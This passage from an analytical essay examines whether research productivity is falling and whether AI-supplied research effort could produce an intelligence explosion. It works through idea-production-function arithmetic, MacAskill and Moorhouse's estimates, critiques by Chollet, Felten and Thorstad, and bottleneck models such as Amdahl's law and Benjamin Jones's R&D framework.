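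Most of the absolute improvement did come before 1970. But the death rate fell by about 2.3 per cent a year both from 1900 to 1970 and from 1970 to 2024. In percentage terms, the decline slowed only in the last 30 years, to about 1 per cent a year. DeBoer anticipates the objection that little room for improvement is left, and replies that this proves his point. Limited room for improvement does support the claim that future gains will matter less, but it doesn't show that medical research has become less capable. Japan's rate of about 2 per 1,000 also suggests that the United States could do much better with existing knowledge.

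In *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, Crawford replies to Gordon that every invention happens only once. This is true, but Gordon's argument still holds if later inventions are less valuable than electricity and plumbing were. The slow growth since 1970, despite computers, is better evidence for Gordon's view.

*Isolated narratives of progress* explains apparent stagnation differently, as the expected result of many S-curves that rise at different speeds and haven't yet begun to reinforce each other. Whether this could explain fifty slow years depends on how many technologies matter. If growth came from 100 independent technologies of equal size, their ups and downs would mostly cancel out. A long pause is more plausible if growth depends on a few very important ones, as Gordon believes.

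### Crawford's position

Crawford was not convinced at first that progress had slowed. In 2020, he suggested asking separately how large each S-curve is and how many are rising at once. He quoted Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who hope that science is an endless frontier and suggest that it may have slowed because researchers focus too much on established fields. In a later essay, "Technological stagnation: Why I came around", he accepted that the slowdown was real. A historical comparison supports this view, since 1870–1970 brought revolutions in energy, transport, manufacturing, medicine and communication, while most of the dramatic changes since then have come from computing.

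However, he denies that ideas getting harder to find is enough to explain the slowdown. In *Draft for comment*, he points out that growth accelerated over thousands of years, held steady for about 150, and slowed only in the last 50 or so. If difficulty were all that mattered, progress would have been fastest in the Stone Age, before anyone had found the easy ideas. He argues that ideas get harder to find while people get better at finding them, because there are more researchers with better tools, and that the growth rate depends on the balance between the two.

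In the idea production function, this balance holds, and growth stays steady, when λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. With Jones's values for the US economy (λ = 1, β = 3), research effort that grows by 6 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 2 per cent. If growth in effort drops to 3 per cent, technological growth eventually drops to 1 per cent, even though β hasn't changed. So growth can slow without ideas suddenly becoming harder to find. Crawford suspects that changes in scientific, corporate and legal institutions explain much of the slowdown.

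In *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find*, Holden Karnofsky argues that further stagnation is the default, because ideas naturally get harder to find. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since he also names population growth as a way to avoid stagnation. Crawford's optimism about the future is less well supported than his account of the past. In a 2023 summary, *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, he wrote that he saw no reason for the long-term pattern of acceleration to end. But he accepts that if the population stopped growing and nothing else replaced human researchers, Jones's model implies that growth would fade towards zero. He proposes AI researchers as one solution.

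### Bits and atoms

Some evidence supports Thiel's contrast. Singh and colleagues estimate that 106 of the 174 fields in computing and communications improved faster than computer chips, compared with about 6 per cent of all other fields. In Farmer and Lafond's sample of measured costs, only DNA sequencing and four electronic products got cheaper by more than 12 per cent a year.

But physical technology is still improving, even if more slowly, and solar panels, batteries and rockets have all become cheaper. The boundary between physical and digital technology is also blurred. Ultima made sequencing cheaper partly by replacing a costly glass part with a silicon wafer and partly by using machine learning to interpret the images. Computer chips are physical products too, and making them involves some of the hardest engineering problems in any industry.

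Games also complicate the contrast between bits and atoms. Their graphics are close to pure computing, and the hardware improved enormously, yet players noticed less and less of the improvement. Progress in bits can therefore lose its value to users just as progress in atoms can. DeBoer makes a similar point about AI systems that write and draw, arguing that people already had more text and images than they could use. He also says that software has never crossed into the physical world, which is hard to reconcile with its role in sequencing.

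### What a fair sample would need

A fair test of premise 1 would start from a list of fields drawn up without looking at how fast they progressed, such as every patent category or every type of product people buy. Researchers would have to update the list over time, because a list fixed in 1970 would miss DNA sequencing and one made today would miss abandoned technologies. Researchers would also have to choose the measures in advance, preferably several for each field, so that aviation could not count as a failure on speed alone or a success on fuel use alone.

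They would then need data on research effort in each field, and would have to weight the fields by spending to draw conclusions about the whole economy. They would also need long records. Suppose a technology's rate of improvement falls from 10 to 5 per cent a year, with the random variation that Farmer and Lafond found. Detecting the change at the usual level of statistical confidence would take roughly 30 years of data before it and 30 years after. Pooling many technologies would greatly shorten the records needed, but only if their random variations were mostly independent.

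No existing sample meets all these conditions. Bloom and colleagues' data on listed companies come closest, because they measure effort and include far more than a few famous cases. Research productivity fell in most of those companies. But the data measure sales and similar outcomes instead of technical performance, and they leave out unlisted companies, where a new field may well begin.

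## Whether AI could supply enough research effort to offset falling returns

Falling research productivity slows progress only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to make up for it. In the United States, rising effort has made up for most of the fall since the 1930s. The sceptical argument therefore depends on premise 4, that the effort AI supplies will not grow faster than research gets harder.

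### A jump in effort compared with steady growth in effort

Taking logarithms of the idea production function (growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)) and differentiating with respect to time shows how the growth rate itself changes:

percentage change in the growth rate = λ × (growth of L) − β × (growth of A)

Setting the right side to zero gives the balance between effort and difficulty that Crawford describes:

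steady growth of A = λ × (growth of L) / β

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives the same ratio for research on AI itself.

Suppose that λ = 1 and β = 3, technology improves by 1 per cent a year, and research effort rises a hundredfold overnight and then stays constant. Growth jumps to 100 per cent a year, but each doubling of technology makes the next percentage gain eight times as hard. If the level of technology, A, starts at 1, then A³ rises by 3 a year. Technology doubles when A³ reaches 8, which takes 7/3 ≈ 2.3 years. At the old effort, A³ would rise by only 0.03 a year.

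| Technology level | Years needed at the old effort | Years needed at 100 times the effort | Growth rate at the end, at 100 times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 233 | 2.3 | 12.5% |
| 2 to 4 | 1,867 | 19 | 1.6% |
| 4 to 8 | 14,933 | 149 | 0.2% |

After 33 years, growth is back at 1 per cent a year and still falling. An economy that never had the jump but raised its effort by 3 per cent every year would grow at a steady 1 per cent and overtake the first economy after about 216 years.

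If effort keeps growing by 3 per cent a year after the jump, technology ends up permanently 4.6 times as advanced as it would have been without the jump, but its growth rate returns to 1 per cent a year. Growth models of this kind, including the one in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), distinguish what determines the level of technology from what determines its long-run growth rate. A large AI workforce that never expanded after it arrived would therefore speed up progress only temporarily. For technology to grow steadily by 10 per cent a year, effort would have to grow by 30 per cent a year, and for technology's growth rate to keep rising, effort would have to grow faster and faster.

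### An estimate of AI research effort

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates how fast AI research effort could grow. It measures that effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to contribute as much. In early 2025, the computation used to train the largest AI models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. Together, these trends increased "effective" training computation more than tenfold a year. The computation available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year.

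They then assume that developers use all the progress in training to make models cheaper to run, without making them smarter. If the cost of running the same model falls to a tenth each year, and the computing power available to run it grows 2.5-fold, the number of AI researchers grows 25-fold a year. Prices support the assumed fall in cost. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), and within three years a better model cost about $0.04.

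The theoretical support is weaker. They calculate in a footnote that halving a model's running cost by making it smaller takes about four times as much effective training computation. By that rule, a tenfold increase in effective training computation makes models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run, and the number of AI researchers grows eightfold a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4 per cent a year. They divide AI's annual growth of 2,400 per cent, a 25-fold increase, by 4 per cent. But the equation for steady growth uses continuously compounded rates, and with those rates AI research effort is growing about 82 times as fast as human research effort.

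Their discount for falling returns uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With this λ, a hundredfold rise in effort makes research only about 30 times as fast. They ask how much effort it would take to achieve a century of technological progress in a decade. Making progress ten times as fast immediately requires 10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5 times as much effort. To maintain that pace as problems get harder, effort must then grow ten times as fast as it does now, by 40 per cent a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold. If effort instead rises smoothly from its present level, the early years contribute less progress, and the required increase under the same equation is a few thousandfold.

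Even their conservative scenario supplies far more than this. It covers the decade after AI matches the contribution of all human researchers, and assumes that training runs have stopped growing, algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computation available for running models doubles each year. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress at today's rate. Solving their equation in continuous time gives slightly less, about 280 years.

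This argument directly challenges premise 4. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that ideas get harder to find and, like the sceptics, count AI systems as additional researchers. They also recognize that experiments and equipment would make progress slower than the equation predicts.

### Doubts about the estimate

The figure for AI research effort includes improvements in hardware and software, but the figure for human effort leaves out the better computers and instruments that people get each year. If those tools have in effect added another 4 per cent a year to human effort, β would have to be 4.8 instead of 2.4 to fit the past growth of technology, because effort would have grown twice as fast for the same result. With AI effort growing fivefold a year, technology would then grow at a steady rate of about 25 per cent a year instead of 50, which is still 20 times the rate assumed for today.

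The trends could also slow down together. If better algorithms stopped arriving, companies would probably buy fewer chips. The conservative scenario allows for part of this by assuming no growth in training runs, but it still assumes that the computation for running models doubles every year. The trends have held over many factors of ten, so there is no particular reason to expect them to stop next year, but this doesn't show that they will last for another ten-million-fold increase. The estimate also doesn't cover when AI will match human researchers, and the acceleration starts only then.

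Nobody knows whether the equation holds for such large increases in effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* tries a logarithmic alternative in a footnote. At today's level, 1 per cent more effort still makes progress 0.75 per cent faster, but each fivefold increase adds only about 1.8 percentage points to the growth rate. A ten million-fold increase then raises growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year. Because growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade, the decade brings about 70 years' worth of progress instead of 300. This version also leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so the true figure would be lower still.

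The logarithmic version can't describe the past, because it implies that technology would have got worse when research effort was less than about a quarter of today's. But the usual equation has been fitted only to a roughly 20-fold rise in effort. The two equations give similar results for small increases in effort and very different results for huge ones, and there have been no huge increases in the past to test them on.

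### Whether a smarter researcher equals several ordinary ones

The estimate of 25-fold growth assumes that AI researchers increase in number but not in ability. Developers could instead use the same computing power to run fewer, smarter systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that this would often be more valuable. They point out that people differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times as productive as their peers. Their most obvious measure of productivity is citations, which also depend on fame and luck, so the real difference may well be smaller.

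In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) cites a 1999 chess game as evidence that numbers are a poor substitute for skill. Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

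The match is weaker evidence than it seems. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum, while the team couldn't see his thinking. The team also played far better than its best individual members, so the extra people did help. And researchers can divide a field into thousands of separate problems, whereas a chess team has to agree on a single move.

AI systems could avoid one of the main difficulties of human research, which is that skilled scientists can't copy their skill to others. People have to educate every new scientist from the beginning, while a developer who has one excellent AI researcher can run a thousand copies of it. But the copies might all have the same ideas, in which case they would duplicate more of each other's work than a thousand different people would.

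Yudkowsky also uses human evolution to argue that returns to intelligence don't fall steeply. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, though the later step produced large gains in ability. He calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified. The comparison is about how hard it was for evolution to produce better brains, and doesn't show how much a better brain speeds up scientific progress.

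If one smarter researcher is worth a fixed number of ordinary ones, better AI has the same effect as a one-off jump in L. It could matter more if some problems are too hard for any number of ordinary researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes making AI more capable from making it cheaper to run. In its model, greater capability alone can't sustain an acceleration, because the number of AI researchers stays fixed. Efficiency gains keep adding researchers, as population growth does.

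### Chollet's linear progress and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet claimed in *The Singularity is not coming* that science advances at a constant pace even though its resources grow exponentially. He wrote that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then rose about tenfold in 50 years, yet physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He also thought computer scientists' knowledge was only a few times broader than in 1960, although computers had become a million times faster. He repeated the claim in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". These are an expert's impressions, not measurements, and they mainly support premise 2, that the remaining advances are harder.

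They don't establish premise 4. Suppose each equal step forward is harder than the last by a constant factor, as Chollet proposes. This is a steeper rise in difficulty than any fixed β implies. If effort grows at a constant percentage rate, progress settles into a constant amount each year, proportional to how fast effort grows. If AI made effort grow fivefold a year instead of 4 per cent, each year would bring about 41 times as much progress. Chollet acknowledges that a fast enough increase in resources would produce better than linear progress, so his claim that AI would stagnate assumes that resources won't increase that fast.

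In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky accepts that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, but he blames badly run human institutions more than the difficulty of the problems. This challenges premise 2, and also premise 3 (that AI adds to research the way more researchers did), because a single AI system might not have the same institutional problems.

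In 2013, Yudkowsky thought that human science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, since the decades after 1970 brought no more change than the decades before, despite far more researchers. He considered two explanations that would also limit AI. Problems might get harder about as fast as fields add scientists, or each discovery might have to wait for the one before it, leaving extra people with little to do. But he preferred explanations specific to people, such as scientists who cling to old theories until they retire, funders who can't recognize good work, and organizations in which only a few members feel able to do something important. He conceded that he has only a distant grasp of most scientific fields and that the sociology of science isn't his subject.

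The historical data on growth can't settle this, because they mainly reveal the ratio of λ to β. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, with technology growing by 1.25 per cent a year and effort by 4 per cent, fit λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 as well as they fit λ = 0.25 and β = 0.8. In the second case, ideas get harder to find much more slowly, but adding researchers helps very little. If λ is low because human institutions waste effort, AI systems that work together better could have a λ near 1, and the same growth in effort would produce four times as much steady growth. If λ is low because discoveries have to come one after another, AI systems would gain nothing from working together better. Yudkowsky's explanation is possible, but he has no evidence that distinguishes it from the other.

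His most concrete example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed humanity's accumulated skill at the game in three days. This shows that machines aren't limited to the pace at which people built up a body of knowledge. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so the program never had to wait for an experiment.

Chollet makes the general claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially in practice, and MIRI replies with a graph of world GDP. The graph is a good answer to the claim about outcomes, but it doesn't show that exponential progress is possible with constant effort, because the world's population and research effort were growing along with its economy.

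Yudkowsky also asks what would happen if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times as fast but their computers did not. He guesses that progress would be perhaps 50 times as fast, whereas making only the computers 1,000 times as fast would make progress at most five times as fast. He has no data for either number. Chollet disagrees with him and thinks that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

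### The chess analogy

Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, offers a different reason to doubt an acceleration. Chess skill is measured by *Elo rating*, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 per cent of the points in their games. Chess programs' ratings rose in an almost straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and the programs' efficiency both grew exponentially. Felten suggests that designing better machines might be like chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bring only linear gains in its ability to design the next one.

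Felten gives a simple model in which the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. A machine that went from a thousand to a million units of intelligence would then improve only twice as fast as before, and its intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. This supports premise 4 in a different way, because even much smarter machines would contribute little more effective effort. Felten says nobody can know whether machine design follows this model, though he finds it very plausible.

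Readers objected that the straight line in chess programs' Elo ratings depends on the choice of scale. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018), Felten accepts that any linear measure can be converted into an exponential one. Programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, so the ratio of a program's game score to that of a fixed opponent rose by about a third every year, which is exponential growth. Felten defends Elo as the more natural scale because chess organizations adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation's skill classes are each 200 Elo points wide.

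That justifies using Elo to rank players, but not to measure research effort. A forecast would require knowing how much more useful work a better system does, and neither scale measures that. The same problem arose with chips, where the choice between measuring progress in transistors and in percentages could determine whether research productivity appeared to fall or rise.

Chess skill also has a limit, since nobody can do better than perfect play. Felten cites an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3,600 points and that AlphaZero, then the strongest program, rated around 3,500. He therefore expected progress to flatten within a few years on either scale. Research may have a limit too, but nobody can calculate it from fixed rules, so the flattening of chess ratings is weak evidence that research is close to one.

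### Thorstad's case against sustained explosive growth

Thorstad uses this kind of evidence to argue against the singularity hypothesis. Ordinary exponential growth is usually too slow for the explosion that defenders of the hypothesis expect. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In a much faster model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

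Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs equally strong evidence, and warns against assuming that past trends will continue. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a famous model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity by 2026, but growth slowed instead.

Thorstad argues that research is getting harder and also that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad asks defenders of explosive growth to name a measure that has consistently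 grown exponentially, and says they haven't provided a plausible one.

One candidate measure is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in 2025 that this length was doubling about every seven months, and METR, which measures it, has since found faster growth. But this measure has the same problem as Elo ratings, because a system that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful to a research team.

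Thorstad also answers two philosophers who expect an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers argues that any increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was not vastly more intelligent than other people, helped design the computer, while most people designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of a new field, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries were also more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example may show the value of a particular skill rather than general intelligence. These objections to Chalmers's argument are strong, but they don't show that his conclusion is false.

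Bostrom's model assumes that computing capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant design effort. Thorstad points out that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold. Correcting this assumption doesn't by itself prevent an explosion, because Jones's β for chips is very low. If research effort grew in proportion to chip density, it would easily outpace the rising difficulty, and growth would still accelerate. Thorstad's argument therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, and the evidence for that claim depends on a disputed choice of measure.

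Thorstad's conclusion is also compatible with a very large acceleration. At 1.25 per cent a year, a century of progress makes technology about 3.5 times as advanced, much less than one order of magnitude. Thorstad sets aside economic claims weaker than the singularity hypothesis, calling them highly contentious but worth serious consideration. The century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe requires research effort to grow enormously, but it doesn't require intelligence to grow without limit.

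## What more intelligence cannot speed up in research

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort in human researchers, but human researchers also grow bacteria, bolt sensors to wings and persuade patients to join trials. An AI system in a data centre can't do these things without robots or human help, and nobody can learn in one year what a treatment does over five years. If AI speeds up only the thinking, the other steps may hold progress back however fast AI effort grows. This is a reason to doubt a large acceleration even if easy ideas are plentiful and β is zero.

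### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives the formula and applies the same reasoning to people working with AI:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

How much AI speeds up a research project depends on the share of the original time spent on work that AI can accelerate, and on how many times faster AI makes that work. Suppose a project takes ten years, nine for thinking and one for an experiment. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 years, so it goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI makes the thinking a hundred times as fast, the project takes 1.09 years. Even if the thinking took no time, the experiment would still take a year, so the project can never go more than ten times as fast.

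The law assumes a fixed amount of work, but as Liang notes, John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more computing power often take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. A drug company with better AI could put ten drugs into trials at once instead of one. Patients would not get the first drug any earlier, but ten times as many drugs would arrive from then on, if the company could find enough patients and money. Working in parallel helps less when each discovery depends on the last, because the waiting times then add up.

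### Benjamin Jones's model

Amdahl's law also leaves out money. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, adds a research budget. (Charles Jones, who estimated β, is a different economist.) In his model, research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. "Machines" includes AI but also microscopes and particle accelerators. A laboratory spends a fixed budget in whatever way produces the fastest progress, which is

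dZ/dt = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Z is the outcome that the research is meant to improve, such as survival with a certain disease, and r is the amount of work done on each task. ζ (zeta) is a constant, and φ (phi) corresponds to 1 − β in the idea production function. θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. At θ = 1, the formula takes an ordinary average, so a lot of work on one task makes up for too little on another. At θ = −1, the case that corresponds to Amdahl's law, it takes a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values. For example, with two tasks and r = 1 for both, both averages are 1. If r rises to a million for one task, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean stays just below 2.

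Suppose machines become k times as productive at the tasks they already do, and that they account for a share s of research spending. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

(1 − (1 − k^(−b)) × s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Wages make up about two thirds of R&D spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones often sets s to 1/3. With θ = −1, b is 1/2. If machines become 100 times as productive, k^(−b) is 0.1, and progress speeds up by a factor of (1 − 0.9/3)^(−2) = 0.7^(−2) ≈ 2.04. Infinitely productive machines would raise that factor only to (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25.

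Amdahl's law alone would give a limit of 1.5 in this case, since a third of the work disappears. Jones's limit is higher because the laboratory no longer has to spend a third of its budget on machines. It can hire 1.5 times as many people for the remaining tasks, which raises the limit to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The lower limit is more realistic if the remaining work is mostly waiting for patients to recover or relapse, which more money can't speed up.

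The limit is also lower if AI does only some of the machines' work, because better AI doesn't improve other machines, such as centrifuges. If AI does half of the machines' tasks, even infinitely productive AI speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.44.

*Marginal returns to intelligence* therefore diminish in the model. At first, making machines 1 per cent more productive speeds up progress by 0.33 per cent. Once they are 100 times as productive, another 1 per cent speeds it up by only about 0.05 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main equation instead uses a constant elasticity of 0.75, so their forecast has no such ceiling.

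Machines can also take over tasks that people do now, which raises the ceiling much more. The table assumes that θ = −1 and that machines are infinitely productive at everything they do. The last column uses Amdahl's law, which applies if extra money can't speed up the remaining human tasks.

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up in Jones's model | Maximum speed-up if money can't help |
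|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 9 | 3 |
| 75% | 36 | 6 |
| 90% | 225 | 15 |

Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. To achieve this with θ = −1, machines would have to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that people do now, however good the machines were. If they took over 60 per cent, they would need to become about 100 times as productive, but if they took over 80 per cent, about ten times would be enough. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than extraordinary ability at a few.

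The results depend heavily on θ, and the evidence for its value is indirect. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones studied how the success of research teams depends on their members, and found a θ of about −1 in the typical field. But they studied people with different track records, so the finding may not apply to machines. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as dramatically. This suggests that calculation was not the main bottleneck in economics, though it doesn't show what would happen if machines could also choose the questions and collect the data.

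The model describes the immediate effect of better AI. If problems get harder, that effect fades, as it would after any one-off jump in research effort. Jones adds that the wider economy has bottlenecks too, because overall growth depends most on the industries that improve slowly. Even so, a modest acceleration would matter if it lasted. Over 150 years, growth of 1.8 per cent a year raises living standards to about 15 times their starting level, and growth of 2.6 per cent raises them to almost 50 times.

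### Amodei's limiting factors and his forecast for biology

Jones took the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who used it in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his comparison with an air force, which gains little from more pilots if it has run out of planes. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive page about the essay, lists the five factors that he thinks would limit even millions of brilliant AI systems:

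- Experiments take real time, because cells and animals grow at their own speed.
- Some problems need data that nobody has collected yet.
- Some systems are so complex that even an excellent model can't predict them far ahead.
- People may resist a change, and some steps legally require their involvement.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of thinking can remove.

In a passage that Brothers Judd quotes, Amodei says that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", but that he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very capable people would solve much faster. He forecasts that powerful AI could make biological discovery at least ten times as fast, delivering the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

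He mainly argues that a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, drive much of the progress in biology, and that people could have made many of them earlier. Biologists first saw CRISPR sequences in bacteria in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize they could use the system to edit genes. A delay like that comes mostly from a lack of insight, which AI might supply. The example is somewhat selective, because biologists also needed many more bacterial genomes before they could work out what the sequences were for.

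The forecast that AI could bring a century of medical progress in a decade is harder to defend for treatments than for laboratory discoveries. Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, and human trials take up roughly half of that. Development can become ten times as fast only if the steps that AI can't accelerate fit into a tenth of the present time. That would require much shorter trials, or far more of them at once. In the laboratory, AI could choose the experiments and robots could run them around the clock.

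Thinking itself might also have a limit. Noahpinion quotes Chollet's conjecture that raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, so improvements eventually become marginal. Chollet accepts that machines would still be faster and have better memories than people, so his conjecture is only about the quality of each decision. Nobody has measured how close the best human researchers come to the optimum.

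### Thinking time in the four fields

No study seems to have measured how much of the delay in antibiotics, games, supersonic flight or tall buildings is time spent thinking, so the percentages in the table are rough estimates based on how such projects usually go. They cover only funded projects. The fifth column applies Amdahl's law, assuming that AI makes the thinking instant and changes nothing else. The last column describes demand, which faster thinking would not increase by itself.

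| Project | Thinking | Trials, building and tests | Permission | Maximum speed-up | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New antibiotic | 25% | 65% | 10% | 1.3 | Few, because doctors hold it in reserve |
| Big-budget game | 80% | 20% | almost none | 5 | Many, but few want sharper images |
| Supersonic airliner | 30% | 55% | 15% | 1.4 | Few at the likely fares |
| Kilometre-high tower | 15% | 80% | 5% | 1.2 | Very few |

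In antibiotic development, the thinking includes choosing a target, designing molecules and interpreting results. Even if AI did all of this instantly, a company would still have to make the compounds, test them in animals and run trials. However, better choices at the start would mean fewer failed trials, which is an important benefit.

Video games are the opposite case because programming, art and animation all happen on computers, so AI could eventually do most of the work. People would still record actors and watch players try the game, but a studio might finish a game in a little over a year instead of six years.

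Concorde is a rough guide to how long a supersonic aircraft takes to develop. Britain and France agreed to build it in 1962, it first flew in 1969, and it began carrying paying passengers in 1976. Engineers spent the second half of those 14 years mostly testing, modifying and certifying aircraft that already existed. Better simulations could have caught some problems before anyone built the parts.

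For Jeddah Tower, a lack of money can matter more than anything in the table. The developer expects to finish the tower 17 years after it was announced, but work stopped for seven of those years, and a cleverer design would not have prevented the halt.

### Mathematics and the work of checking proofs

Mathematicians need little equipment and no test subjects. Jones uses pure mathematics as an example of a field where superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously. The remaining work would be checking proofs and deciding which questions matter.

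The *Erdős problems* show how large that work can be. These are more than a thousand questions posed by Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind tried an AI system on 700 that the site listed as open. The system filtered its own answers, and experts then graded about 200 of them. Roughly two thirds were fundamentally wrong, and most of the correct ones answered a misreading of the question. Only 13 problems had correct answers to the question Erdős meant. Five of those answers seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature.

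AI systems have improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what AI can prove now. But as AI produces more proofs, mathematicians have more to check. Software can do part of the checking. Lean, a widely used *proof assistant*, checks every logical step of a proof written in its own formal language. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, produced a proof of Erdős problem 728 that passed this check.

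A proof that passes Lean's check is very unlikely to contain a logical error, but Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Erdős had worded problem 728 ambiguously, so people had to decide what he meant and search for earlier solutions. Proofs written in ordinary language still need an expert reader, so the number of published AI proofs is a poor measure of established results unless we know how many have passed a formal check or careful review.

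Liang explains why human checking can remain a bottleneck even when AI is very reliable. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes a 100-step task without error only 37 per cent of the time. In Liang's model, human effort grows in proportion to the length of the task, and better AI reduces this effort but doesn't stop it from growing with the task. This result follows largely from assuming that every decision takes a fixed amount of effort and that a constant share of decisions needs human input. Liang accepts that formal proofs and automated tests could remove most of the checking, but people would still have to specify what they want. In mathematics, proof assistants already do some of the checking.

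### Writing software and releasing it

Software is a good test because most of the work happens on a computer and each stage leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, to agents that carry out whole assignments on their own. The table gives the combined effect of all the tools.

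| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180 per cent, but releases by only 30 per cent. The study's explanation is that people still have to review changes, combine them and decide when a product is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In Jones's notation this is θ = −3, a stronger bottleneck than the θ = −1 he usually assumes, and it lowers his limit for infinitely productive machines from 2.25 to about 1.7. The two models have different structures, so the comparison is approximate.

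The gains shrank further when the software reached users. The study looked at four marketplaces, the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Many of the extra apps had almost no users. The apps might be poor, or people might need more time to discover and adopt them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

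Counting releases may understate the benefit, because one release can contain many more improvements than it used to. The study covers mainly public projects and leaves out most software that companies write for themselves. It also isn't a randomized experiment, although developers who adopted non-AI tools showed no similar jump. Still, if AI had increased useful software as much as it increased code, some sign should have appeared in the app stores.

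### What AlphaFold2 changed in biology

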